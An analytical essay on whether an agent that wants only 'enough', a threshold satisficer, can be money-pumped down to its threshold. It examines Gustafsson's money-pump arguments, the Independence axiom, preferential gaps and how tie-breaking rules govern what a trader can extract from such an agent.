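# Can an agent that only wants "enough" be traded down to its threshold?

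## Threshold agents, indifference and money pumps

A satisficer looks for a result that is good enough, while a maximiser looks for the best result it can get. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s, and economists, psychologists and AI researchers have since applied the word to several different kinds of agent. One kind judges each option by its average payoff and stops caring about that average once it reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose this agent's threshold is 100 and it holds 150, and a trader offers it 100 in exchange for the 150. Both amounts are enough, so the agent has no reason to accept or refuse. If it accepts, the trader gains 50.

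Decision theorists' standard test for defective preferences is the money pump: a sequence of offers, known to the agent in advance, through which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. A threshold agent that trades 150 for 100 seems to do something similar, but it is not obvious that this counts as a money pump. Theorists built the test for agents that end up with something they themselves like less, and this agent likes 100 exactly as much as 150. No published work seems to treat this agent in full, so one has to work out its exposure to trades from its definition.

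### Lotteries and preferences

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed sum of money is a lottery with one outcome. The expected value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of 300 or 0 has an expected value of ½ × 300 + ½ × 0 = 150. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. To keep the arithmetic simple, let utility equal the amount of money, so expected utility equals expected value.

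An agent strictly prefers one lottery to another if it wants the first more, and would therefore give up at least some small amount to get it. It is indifferent between two lotteries if it ranks each at least as high as the other. An agent that maximises expected value strictly prefers 150 to 149, and is indifferent between 150 for sure and an even chance of 300 or 0.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational preference, on which an agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the theory by deriving it from four axioms. The most important here is Independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For example, an agent that prefers 90 to 80 must also prefer an even chance of 90 or 0 to an even chance of 80 or 0. The threshold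 agent obeys the axiom in this case but violates it in others.

### Four agents with a threshold

Call the threshold t and set it at 100. The threshold satisficer ranks lotteries by

min(expected value, t),

that is, by the expected value or by 100, whichever is smaller. A lottery with an expected value of 99 scores 99, one with an expected value of 100 scores 100, and so does everything above. Below the threshold the agent wants more, just as a maximiser does. At or above it the agent is indifferent among all lotteries. If it starts with 150 for sure, it has a surplus of 50, the amount by which the expected value of its holding exceeds the threshold.

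How unusual this indifference is comes out with the help of two terms from *Money-Pump Arguments*. A souring of a lottery is a version of it that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and a sweetening is a version that is certainly better. With money as the respect in question, 149 for sure is a souring of 150 for sure, and 151 is a sweetening. A maximiser's indifference does not survive a souring. Take 1 away from the sure 150, and it strictly prefers the even chance of 300 or 0. The threshold satisficer is indifferent between 150 and 149, between 149 and 148, and so on for fifty steps down to 100. The step to 99 is the first that it would refuse. (One might object that money above 100 is no longer something this agent cares about, so that 149 is not a souring of 150 for it at all. But it does care about money, since it prefers 90 to 80. It just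 has no preference that turns on the difference between 150 and 149.)

The capped-utility maximiser is defined in almost the same way as the threshold satisficer, but it maximises the expected value of min(utility, t), so it caps each outcome before averaging. The order matters when there is risk. For the even chance of 300 or 0, the threshold satisficer averages first, gets 150, and caps that at 100. The capped-utility maximiser counts the 300 as 100 and the 0 as 0, and gets an average of 50. It would therefore trade the gamble for a sure 60, while the threshold satisficer would refuse even a sure 99.

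The two agents do, however, rank sure outcomes the same way. The capped-utility maximiser also assigns 150 and 100 the same utility, so it too has no reason to refuse the trader. Yet it satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory, so if trading a sure 150 for a sure 100 is a mistake, it cannot be because the trade violates one of those axioms.

These two agents are easy to confuse. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an AI system whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes. Its target is 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. One reader wrote the agent's goal as the smaller of 9 and the expected number of paperclips, and pointed out that capping the paperclips before averaging gives a different agent. Another reader proposed the first formula as a utility function, and Armstrong answered that this was just a maximiser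 with a bounded utility. Taken literally, the formula does not describe such a maximiser. Any utility function that ranks 300 equal to 100, and both above 0, must rank an even chance of 300 or 0 below 100. The threshold satisficer ranks that gamble equal to 100, so no utility function over sums of money can represent its preferences.

A later question on the same forum, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, draws the distinction correctly and asks for a utility function whose maximiser would behave exactly like the satisficer. The questioner finds only a trivial one, which gives 1 to every world in which the agent acts as the satisficer would and 0 to all others.

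The wiki page *Mild optimization* illustrates how the difference affects behaviour with an AI system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Even with its utility capped this tightly, the system prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance, so it always has more to strive for. A system that only requires an expected utility of 0.95 may stop at either.

A third agent, the two-class satisficer, is indifferent below the threshold as well as above it. It sorts lotteries only into those that pass and those that fail, so 99 is no better to it than 0. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes an algorithm that behaves similarly below the threshold, picking an action at random whenever the average reward of every action is below its aspiration level. The similarity is limited because the algorithm is still learning what the actions are worth, and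 the random choice keeps it searching.

The choice-rule satisficer has the preferences of a maximiser. It prefers 150 to 100 and 151 to 150, but it counts any option at or above the threshold as permissible. Armstrong explained his own model this way in reply to a reader, saying that the utility stands for the agent's ideal preferences and that the agent satisfices by being content with less. A choice-rule satisficer that swaps 150 for 100 therefore ends up with something it likes less, while a threshold satisficer that makes the same swap does not.

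| Lottery | Threshold satisficer | Capped-utility maximiser | Two-class satisficer | Choice-rule satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for sure | 100 | 100 | pass | 150, permissible |
| 100 for sure | 100 | 100 | pass | 100, permissible |
| Even chance of 300 or 0 | 100 | 50 | pass | 150, permissible |
| 80 for sure | 80 | 80 | fail | 80, below threshold |
| Even chance of 160 or 0 | 80 | 50 | fail | 80, below threshold |

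None of these definitions determines which option the agent chooses when several pass. That requires a tie-breaking rule, and the literature has no agreed one. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the satisficer picks uniformly at random among the lotteries whose expected utility reaches the threshold. With outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, it is as likely to take the 5 as the 10. A reply to the forum question about utility functions tentatively suggests that a satisficer might take the passing option with the least expected utility. Under Simon's simpler rule, the agent takes the first passing option it finds.

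### From a stopping rule to a preference

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people with limited information and a limited ability to calculate divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon recognized the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are very satisfactory. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next, and that the two-valued scale may be a fair approximation to a utility that rises more and more slowly.

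Neither reply covers a seller who already has the $25,000 and hands it over for $16,000. Simon did not have such a person in mind either. In the appendix to the article, a seller who receives several offers above his acceptance price on the same day takes the highest. He uses the aspiration level to decide when to stop looking for buyers. The threshold satisficer turns that stopping rule into a preference, reasoning that since 100 is enough to end a search, it is as good as any higher amount. This is a much stronger claim, and it makes the swap from 150 to 100 acceptable.

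Simon's aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. On this account, a person who holds 150 and keeps getting offers above 100 would soon want more than 100, and the trader's offer would no longer be good enough. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, define satisficing by two elements, an adjustable aspiration level and a search. They add that Simon later thought "best so far" a better summary of his idea than "good enough". The threshold satisficer has a fixed level and does not search.

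A threshold on expected value, rather than on outcomes, appears as early as Simon's 1953 draft of his 1955 article, in a rule for finding an alternative whose expected payoff is at least some constant k. The corresponding rule in the published article requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, so an even chance of 300 or 0 would fail. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), which deals with learning through repeated choices among options of unknown payoff, again uses a threshold on averages, defining satisfaction as an expected reward above a value that the decision-maker sets. But these rules too are for finding an acceptable option, and they leave open whether an agent that has found one should be willing to trade it for a worse one.

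### The basic money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first carries more prestige for slightly less money. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more, so the preferences are cyclic.

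The candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for a $20 bribe, and the candidate pays. The dean then offers to replace C with B for another $20, and B with A for $20 more, and the candidate pays each time. The candidate now has A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle. No trade involves a trick or hidden information, since each time the candidate gets a contract they prefer to the one they had.

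A candidate who thinks ahead can avoid this version of the money pump. They foresee that at the last trade they would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B at the second trade would leave them with a soured A, the professorship minus the bribes. They prefer C to that, so they refuse the second trade and keep C. They have made one trade, to something they prefer, and have not paid for anything they could have kept for free.

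Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The candidate holds A, and the dean first offers to replace it with the soured A, which amounts to asking for $20 in return for nothing. If the candidate refuses, he will offer B for A. If the candidate refuses that too, he will offer C for A. Now reason backwards:

1. At the third offer the candidate would take C, because they prefer C to A.
2. At the second offer the real choice is therefore between B and C, and they would take B.
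3. At the first offer the real choice is between the soured A and B. If the bribe is small enough, they prefer even the soured A to B, so they pay.

The candidate knows what is coming and still loses $20, when refusing all three offers would have left them with A for free. Gustafsson argues that preferences which would force an agent into this loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, so the argument does not require that anyone is likely to meet such a dean.

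Both versions depend on strict preferences. The candidate pays the bribe because they prefer what the trade leads to over the alternative, even after the bribe is counted. A threshold satisficer holding 150 strictly prefers nothing to what it has, because its holding already scores 100, the highest score any lottery can get. No offer can therefore oblige it to trade. A trader can only make offers that the agent is free to accept, and the agent's tie-breaking rule determines whether it does.

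## Why the standard money pumps fail against a threshold satisficer

The dean's scheme works only on a candidate whose preferences run in a circle, and a threshold satisficer's cannot. The agent ranks lotteries by a score, min(expected value, 100). Given any two lotteries, either their scores are equal or one is higher, so the agent can always compare them. This satisfies Completeness, the first of the four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The second is Transitivity, which requires that if an agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Any ranking by a number satisfies this too. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have to give A a higher score than A itself, which is impossible.

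Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference, and preferences can be intransitive in other ways. A coffee drinker may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and still prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson has two ways to pump such a person. He can make the options slightly worse until the indifferences become strict preferences and complete the cycle, or he can replace the three options with three lotteries and apply a dominance principle to those. Both methods need an intransitive ranking, so neither works on the threshold satisficer.

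We can't yet conclude that the agent is safe. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) write in *Small amendment arguments* that preferences escape money pumps if they contain no cycle with even one strict preference. Gustafsson rejects a similar claim by earlier writers, because his pumps also work against preferences that have no such cycles but violate Completeness or Independence.

The threshold satisficer satisfies Completeness and the fourth axiom, Continuity. Continuity requires that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefer some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of X and Z. As the probability of X in the mixture rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's expected value rises steadily from that of Z to that of X, so some mixtures have a lower expected value than Y and others a higher one. The remaining axiom is Independence.

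### Two violations of Independence

The threshold satisficer breaks the rule that mixing in a third lottery must not change a preference, and it does so in two ways.

A satisficer with a threshold of 100 scores each option by its expected value, capped at 100, so it is indifferent between 300 and 100. Mixing each amount with 0 by a fair coin toss creates a strict preference. An even chance of 300 or 0 has an expected value of 150 and scores 100, while an even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected value of 50 and scores 50, so the agent prefers the first gamble.

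The satisficer prefers 100 to 60. A 50/50 mix of each with 300 has an expected value of 200 and 180, respectively. Both mixes score 100, so the satisficer is indifferent between them even though it strictly prefers 100 to 60.

In each case the third lottery lies on the other side of the threshold from the smaller of the first two. Mixing in the 0 brings the lotteries down into the range where the agent still wants more, so the extra 200 in the first option begins to matter. Mixing in the 300 raises them above that range, so the missing 40 stops mattering. If all the lotteries on offer lie on the same side of the threshold, the agent obeys the axiom.

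*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes several versions of Independence by their strength. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. The weak version only forbids it from preferring the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A. The strong version, which expected utility theory needs, requires it to prefer the mixture containing A. The strongest version requires an agent to rank the mixtures exactly as it ranks A and B, so mixing must also preserve indifference. The example with 100 and 60 violates the strong version, and the example with 300 and 100 violates the strongest.

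### Mixing never reverses a preference

The weak version survives, and the proof is short. Suppose the threshold satisficer prefers A to B, so that A has the higher score. Then A also has the higher expected value, because capping two numbers at 100 can make them equal but cannot change which is larger. Now mix both with a lottery C, so that the agent gets A or B with probability p and C otherwise. C contributes the same amount to both mixtures and cancels out:

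EV(A mixed with C) − EV(B mixed with C) = p × (EV(A) − EV(B)) > 0.

The mixture containing A therefore has the higher expected value, so its score is at least as high as the other mixture's, and the agent either prefers it or is indifferent. The only property of the agent's preferences that the proof uses is that the agent never strictly prefers a lottery with a lower expected value, so the proof also holds for the two-class satisficer.

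This separates the threshold satisficer from the people who figure in the best-known objection to Independence, the Allais paradox. The economist Maurice Allais compared four lotteries, given here with their prizes in dollars:

- L1: $1 million for sure.
- L2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- L3: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- L4: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

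Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. L1 and L2 share an 89% chance of $1 million, and L3 and L4 differ from them only in replacing that $1 million with nothing. These people therefore reverse their preference when a part common to both lotteries changes, and Gustafsson gives a money pump that exploits this. A threshold satisficer does not share their preferences. The expected values of L1 to L4 are $1 million, $1.39 million, $0.11 million and $0.5 million respectively, so it never prefers L1 to L2, whatever its threshold. With a threshold of $1 million, it is indifferent between L1 and L2 and prefers L4 to L3.

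### The Independence Money Pump

Gustafsson's basic pump for Independence also needs a strict reversal. In his example, someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because the gamble may leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since either option may leave them with nothing and $3 million is the better prize. But each option in the second pair is equivalent to a two-thirds chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing.

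Suppose this person holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million in two stages. With probability two-thirds an event occurs that gives them an even chance of $3 million, and if it does not occur they get nothing. A trader makes two offers, and the person knows about both in advance:

1. Before the event, the trader asks for a small fee in return for nothing.
2. If the person refuses and the event occurs, the trader offers $1 million for sure in exchange for the even chance of $3 million.

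The person can predict that they would accept the second offer, because they prefer the sure $1 million. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore give them a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after the fee, so they pay. Had they refused both offers, they would have kept the same lottery and been richer by the fee whichever way the event went.

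The pump sets two preferences against each other. One makes the person accept the second offer, and the other makes them pay to avoid being in a position to accept it. The threshold satisficer comes closest to this in the example with 100 and 60. Let it hold an even chance of 60 or 300, and ask it for a fee of 1. If it refuses and the 60 comes up, offer it 100 in place of the 60. It would accept that offer, so refusing the fee amounts to an even chance of 100 or 300, with an expected value of 200. Paying the fee gives it an expected value of 179. Both score 100, so it has no need to pay in order to protect itself from its later choice. (A trader can use chance events against this agent in other ways, which do not depend on a reversal.)

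### The premises that would close the gap

Gustafsson also argues that each of the weaker violations, together with some further premises, implies a strict reversal, and then the same pump applies. Since the threshold satisficer has no reversals, it must reject at least one premise in each argument.

For the violation with 100 and 60, the argument of *Money-Pump Arguments* runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers 100 to 60, so it must also prefer a slightly soured 100 to 60. Let the souring be 99.
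2. It prefers 100 to 99, so it must prefer an even chance of 100 or 300 to an even chance of 99 or 300.
3. It is indifferent between an even chance of 100 or 300 and an even chance of 60 or 300. By Transitivity, it must prefer an even chance of 60 or 300 to an even chance of 99 or 300.
4. But it prefers 99 to 60, so its preference has reversed.

The threshold satisficer accepts the first step and rejects the second. It is indifferent between the second step's two lotteries, which have expected values of 200 and 199.5. That step relies on the Strong Principle of Unidimensional Stochastic Dominance, on which an agent that prefers an option to a souring of it must also prefer a lottery that may yield the option to the same lottery with the souring in its place.

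The violation with 300 and 100 needs a longer argument. The agent prefers an even chance of 300 or 0 to an even chance of 100 or 0, so there should be a souring of the first lottery that comes between them. For a threshold satisficer this souring has to be large, since the first 50 only uses up the surplus. Taking 60 off both prizes gives an even chance of 240 or −60 (a debt), with an expected value of 90, which the agent does rank between the two. The rest of the argument goes like this:

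1. An agent must always prefer an option to a souring of it, so this one must prefer 300 to 240.
2. It is indifferent between 300 and 100. By Transitivity, it must prefer 100 to 240.
3. It prefers 0 to −60, so it must prefer an even chance of 240 or 0 to an even chance of 240 or −60. It prefers the latter to an even chance of 100 or 0, so it must prefer an even chance of 240 or 0 to an even chance of 100 or 0.
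4. But by step 2 it prefers 100 to 240, so again its preference has reversed.

Here the threshold satisficer rejects the first step, which rests on what Gustafsson calls the Souring Principle. It is indifferent between 300 and 240, just as it is between 150 and 149. Step 3 causes it no trouble. A different souring would not help either. If the soured lottery's worse prize is below 0, its better prize must be above 100 to keep the expected value above 50, and the agent is indifferent between any such prize and the original 300.

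If we deny that 240 is a souring of 300 for this agent, the argument fails at the same step, because the principle no longer implies that the agent prefers 300 to 240.

Rejecting the Souring Principle may not count much against an agent. The capped-utility maximiser rejects it too, yet satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory, so the principle is an addition to the theory. Gustafsson himself remarks in a footnote that there is nothing irrational about freely losing money if one does not prefer having more of it.

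The dominance principle is harder to dismiss because it starts from a preference the threshold satisficer has, for 100 over 99. It seems odd for the agent to stop caring whether the prize is 100 or 99 when a coin toss decides whether it gets that prize or 300. Gustafsson points out that even people who dislike risk can accept the principle, and that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the preferences in the Allais paradox, accepts a stronger one. The capped-utility maximiser also obeys the principle, since it values the lottery with the 100 prize at 100 and the one with the 99 prize at 99.5.

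Still, the dominance principle is a special case of the strong version of Independence, namely the case in which the less preferred lottery is a souring of the other. An agent that rejects Independence because it only wants enough will reject the special case for the same reason. Gustafsson criticizes one of his own arguments for Transitivity in this way, granting that a premise assumes part of the point at issue. He gives no separate pump for the dominance principle, but says that no compelling violation of Independence conflicts with it. The threshold satisficer's violation does conflict with it, so on his view it is not compelling. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and a money pump was supposed to provide a firmer argument than that.

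The threshold satisficer does accept a weaker dominance principle that Gustafsson uses in the pump for Allais preferences. Roughly, if one gamble gives a soured and less preferred result in every event, the agent must prefer the other gamble. If the threshold satisficer prefers the other gamble's result in every event, each result of the worse gamble has an expected value below 100. The worse gamble as a whole then does too, so the agent prefers the other one. It ignores a loss in one event only when another event makes up for it.

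### Preferential gaps and small changes

An agent may also lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. It then has a preferential gap, meaning it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Van Hees and colleagues discuss the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, making the legal career slightly less successful should be enough to make them prefer the clarinet. If they still have no preference, it seems that they were never indifferent and cannot rank the two careers at all. Philosophers usually make one option slightly better instead, and call this the small-improvement argument.

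A threshold satisficer that holds 150 has no preference between 150 and an even chance of 300 or 0, and it still has none if the sure sum drops to 149. This does not show that it has a gap like the one in Raz's example, because the person in that example prefers the original legal career to the less successful one, while the threshold satisficer is indifferent between 150 and 149.

| No preference between X and Y | X against a slightly soured X | Slightly soured X against Y |
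|---|---|---|
| Maximiser's indifference | Prefers X | Prefers Y |
| Preferential gap | Prefers X | No preference |
| Threshold satisficer with a surplus | Indifferent | Indifferent |

The combination in the second row is impossible for any agent with a complete and transitive ranking. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and the soured X, it must be indifferent between X and the soured X. Van Hees and colleagues prove the general result for three kinds of small change: an option may become slightly better, slightly worse, or different in a way that leaves the agent indifferent between the old and new versions. In the third case, the puzzle arises when the new version, unlike the old one, is strictly better or worse than the other option. Their example is a music lover who has no preference between a Wagner opera and one Bob Dylan concert, likes a second Dylan concert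 exactly as much as the first, but prefers the second to the opera. A complete and transitive ranking rules this out too. For the threshold satisficer, replacing 150 with 149 is a change of the third kind, and it leaves the comparison with every other lottery as it was.

The small-improvement argument therefore does not apply to this agent, because the argument's starting premise does not hold. Someone who only watches the agent choose could still mistake its indifference for a gap in its preferences. With either one, the agent might sometimes pick the sure sum and sometimes the gamble, both before and after a deduction of 1, so the observer would also have to offer it 150 against 149. An agent with a gap would take the 150 every time, while a threshold satisficer might take either.

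### The pump for incomplete preferences

The same difference determines whether the pump for Completeness works. In its simplest version, the person with the two careers starts with the legal one, swaps it for the musical one, and then pays $10 to swap back. They never accept anything they like less than what they are giving up, but they end up with the career they started with and $10 less.

*Money-Pump Arguments* classifies this pump as non-forcing, meaning that no step is irrational but at least one is optional. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps a poor way to exploit anyone, since the person may stop after the first swap, and the trader has then merely exchanged one career for another.

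He also argues that a rational person would not take the first step. Someone who ends up with the legal career minus $10, when they could have kept it for free, has made an irrational sequence of choices, so at least one of those choices must have been irrational. It must be the first, because by the second the free legal career was no longer available, and they did not prefer the musical career to what they chose. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person does afterwards, so the first swap is irrational even if they would have stopped there. The result is a cautious rule against giving up an option for a later choice between a souring of it and something one does not prefer to that souring.

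This caution protects the person from the two-step pump but exposes them to a longer one, the Precaution Money Pump. The person holds the legal career, and the trader makes up to four offers, each only if they have refused the ones before:

1. Pay $10 in return for nothing.
2. Pay $20 in return for nothing.
3. Swap the legal career for the musical one.
4. Swap the legal career for the musical one minus $10.

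At the fourth offer, the person might choose either way. At the third, refusing might leave them with the musical career minus $10 and could not lead to anything they prefer to the musical career, so a cautious person would accept. At the second, they are therefore choosing between the legal career minus $20 and the musical career, and again might choose either way. At the first, refusing might cost them $20 and could not lead to anything they prefer to the legal career minus $10, so a cautious person would pay the $10, even though refusing all four offers would have cost nothing.

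One objection to this reasoning is that a person who knows how they will settle such choices does not need the caution. Gustafsson answers that his argument for caution does not depend on what the person expects to do. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* objects more broadly that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. It adds that one crucial assumption is probably false.

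The dispute would matter for the threshold satisficer only if the pump could apply to indifference, and Gustafsson suggests that it can. In discussing Transitivity, he describes someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston that costs $1. He says that indifference that survives a souring, such as the added $1 cost, is open to a variant of the Precaution Money Pump.

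Suppose the agent has 150. The trader asks it to pay 1 for nothing, then 2 for nothing, then offers an even chance of 300 or 0 for the 150, and finally an even chance of 299 or −1. The possible results are 149, 148, the two gambles with expected values of 150 and 149, and the original 150. All of them score 100. The person with the two careers paid out of caution, because refusing might have led to something worse. For the threshold satisficer, none of these results is worse than another, so it may refuse every offer, and if it does pay 1, it likes the result exactly as much as what it had.

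Larger fees do not make the pump work. If the trader asks for 60 and then 120, the agent would be left with 90 or 30. It likes both of these less than 150, but it also likes them less than either gamble at full value, so it refuses to pay.

The traveller in Gustafsson's example is vulnerable because they prefer the free trip to Boston to the one that costs $1. Unlike the threshold satisficer's indifference, theirs is intransitive. The pump would work against the threshold satisficer only if it also preferred 150 to 149, and then it would no longer be a threshold satisficer. The choice-rule satisficer comes close to such an agent, since it prefers 150 to 149 but may choose either. It can swap 150 for the gamble, then the gamble for 149, and end up with something it likes less.

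The trader gains little from such a detour in either case, since both agents may accept 149 for 150 as a direct swap.

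## Swaps that take the agent down to its threshold

Plain swaps can't bring the agent's expected value below its threshold. In a plain swap, the trader offers to exchange the agent's holding for something else, and no chance event comes between one offer and the next. A threshold satisficer with 150 and a threshold of 100 accepts only if the new holding scores at least as high as the old one. The old one scores 100, so the new one must have an expected value of at least 100. After the swap, the agent again holds something that scores 100, so the same condition applies to the next offer. The trader therefore gets at most the surplus of 50, however many swaps the agent accepts.

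The trader can reach this limit with a single swap, 100 for 150. An agent that starts below its threshold has no surplus and loses nothing, because it strictly prefers 80 to any smaller amount. In general, the most that plain swaps can take is

max(0, expected value of the holding − t).

The limit is the same if the agent knows all the offers in advance. It would refuse a last offer that took it below 100. Refusing any earlier offer therefore still leads to a result that scores 100, so the agent never follows a path that it expects to end lower.

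The two-class satisficer has the same limit on its losses as long as its holding meets the threshold. Below the threshold it has no limit, because it is indifferent between holdings there too. If it starts with 99, which is below the threshold, a trader can take everything it has and everything it can borrow.

The candidate with cyclic preferences is in a similar position, because the dean can repeat his scheme as often as he likes. *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a "ruinous" pump in which a candidate who thinks ahead pays over $1,000,000 at the start for a contract they could have kept for free. This requires only that their preferences among the contracts stay the same when every contract gains or loses the same small amount of money. The book outlines a version for incomplete preferences too, in which the trader first asks for a large sum in return for going away, and a person who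 refuses faces a long series of smaller pumps with gradually smaller payments.

After each of these losses, the victim will still accept the next one. But a threshold satisficer that has lost its surplus holds 100, and it strictly prefers that to anything less.

### How the agent settles ties

The trader may get anything from 0 to 50, depending on how the agent breaks ties. The agent loses nothing if it keeps its current holding whenever it is indifferent, but it loses 50 at the first offer of 100 if it accepts every tie.

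Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to accept a tie. If each accepted offer takes 5, the trader needs ten acceptances to bring the agent down to 100, which takes 20 offers on average. A trader that offers 100 straight away, and repeats the offer until the agent accepts, needs only two on average. A lower probability of acceptance only delays the loss if the trader can keep asking. An agent that accepts a tie 1% of the time loses its whole surplus to this second trader after 100 offers on average.

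The agent could toss the coin once for each pair of options and remember the result. It would then keep its 150 against an offer of 100 half the time. But the trader could next offer 101, which calls for a new toss, then 102, and so on. By the time the offers reach 149, the agent has almost certainly accepted one.

A trader can also exploit an agent that chooses at random without repeating its offer. The satisficer in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* picks uniformly among the options that reach its threshold. If the trader offers nine contracts at once, each worth 100 and differing only in the colour of the paper, the agent has a one in ten chance of keeping its 150.

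This is a drawback of an idea with some appeal in AI safety. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design an agent that only has to keep its expected results within a given range. They suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful safety measure in itself, since a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That seems right when nobody has arranged the options, but a trader who arranges them can make the harmful action as likely as they want.

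Under Simon's rule of taking the first option that passes, whether the agent can be traded down depends on the order of the options. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) models a satisficer that goes through a list and stops at the first item ranked at or above its threshold. Such an agent keeps its own 150 if that comes first on the list, but takes the trader's 100 if that comes first instead. Whoever writes the list therefore decides who gets the surplus. The same paper contrasts this with satisficing over sets, where an observer cannot distinguish the satisficer from an agent that maximises some preference. For instance, an agent that always inspects options in the same fixed order behaves as if, among the options that pass, it preferred those earlier in that order.

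The agent loses the most under a rule tentatively suggested on a forum, that a satisficer take the option with the least expected utility among those that meet its threshold. Such an agent would hand over 50 the first time anyone gave it the chance.

The agent could avoid these swaps by keeping its current holding whenever it is indifferent, which sacrifices nothing by its own preferences. This rule has to specify what counts as keeping, though. Suppose the agent's contract for 150 turns into one for 100 unless the agent signs a renewal. An agent that breaks ties by doing nothing ends up with 100, while one that breaks them by keeping what it has will sign and stay at 150. The rule also gives no answer when the agent must choose between two new things. If it has 80 and can get either 100 or 150, it prefers both to its holding and is indifferent between them.

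*Beyond Best Response* (2026) measures how much can depend on ties in a different setting, a security game in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker responds. The standard solution assumes that an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the defender. In the paper's simulations, the defender gets −77.55 if this assumption holds, but as little as −78.87 if the attacker breaks ties the other way. The paper calls this difference of 1.32 the "tie tax". The defender can protect against it with an alternative plan that yields about −77.8 against all the tie-sensitive attackers, about 0.25 less than the standard plan yields when ties go the defender's way.

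The threshold satisficer is indifferent among all holdings worth 100 or more, so the best tie-breaking rule preserves its whole surplus of 50 and the worst loses all of it. It could protect the surplus without giving anything up by keeping what it has, but it has no reason to do so because it does not mind the loss.

### Breaking ties in favour of more

A designer might want the agent to take the larger amount whenever two options tie. This agent never gives up any of its surplus. It also turns out to be an ordinary maximiser of expected value. To prove this, take any two lotteries X and Y such that X has the higher expected value:

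1. If Y has an expected value below 100, then X has the higher score, and the agent chooses X.
2. If Y has an expected value of 100 or more, both lotteries score 100, and the tie-breaking rule selects X.

The agent therefore always chooses the lottery with the higher expected value. From a longer menu, it chooses an option with the highest expected value, because it prefers that option to any with a lower one. If the expected values are equal, neither the agent nor the maximiser has a preference.

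This agent would make the same choices if its threshold were 0 or a million. Even if it is indifferent between 150 and 100, its behaviour would never show this, because it takes the 150 every time. Someone who wants a satisficer to avoid the extreme things a maximiser might do gains nothing from an agent with this rule.

Under a weaker rule, the agent would refuse a swap only if the swap is certain to leave it poorer. It would refuse to trade its 150 for 100. But it might trade the 150 for an even chance of 300 or 0, and then trade that gamble for 100, since neither swap is certain to leave it poorer.

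### Sweeteners

A trader can get most people to accept a swap they are indifferent to by adding a little money. This does not work on a threshold satisficer with a surplus. If its threshold is 100 and it holds 150, it scores its holding, an offer of 151 and an offer of 10,000 all at 100. If it keeps its holding whenever it is indifferent, it refuses both offers. More money can persuade it to trade only when its holding is worth less than 100.

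Another kind of sweetener can work if the agent breaks ties using a second goal, such as spending less effort. Suppose collecting its 150 takes an hour of paperwork, and the trader offers 100 that takes 59 minutes to collect. Both options score 100 and the trader's offer takes less effort, so the agent strictly prefers it. Saving one second would have been enough. A maximiser that values its time at 1 per minute would give up 50 only to save more than 50 minutes.

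This is a worse position for the agent than a plain tie, in which its preferences would allow the swap but not require it. Because they now require it, the trader no longer needs to repeat the offer or rely on chance. Whether the deal wrongs an agent that prefers it is a separate question. A second goal can also protect the surplus. For example, an agent that also wants to save time will refuse the swap if signing the trader's contract takes a minute and saves no time in return.

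The limit of 50 remains in place, because the agent considers effort only when the scores are equal. It won't trade 100 for 99, however much effort that would save. For the same reason, an agent below the threshold will accept any amount of effort for any gain in money. If it has 99, it will work a thousand hours to reach 99.01. A trader who can't take money from such an agent may still get a lot of cheap labour from it.

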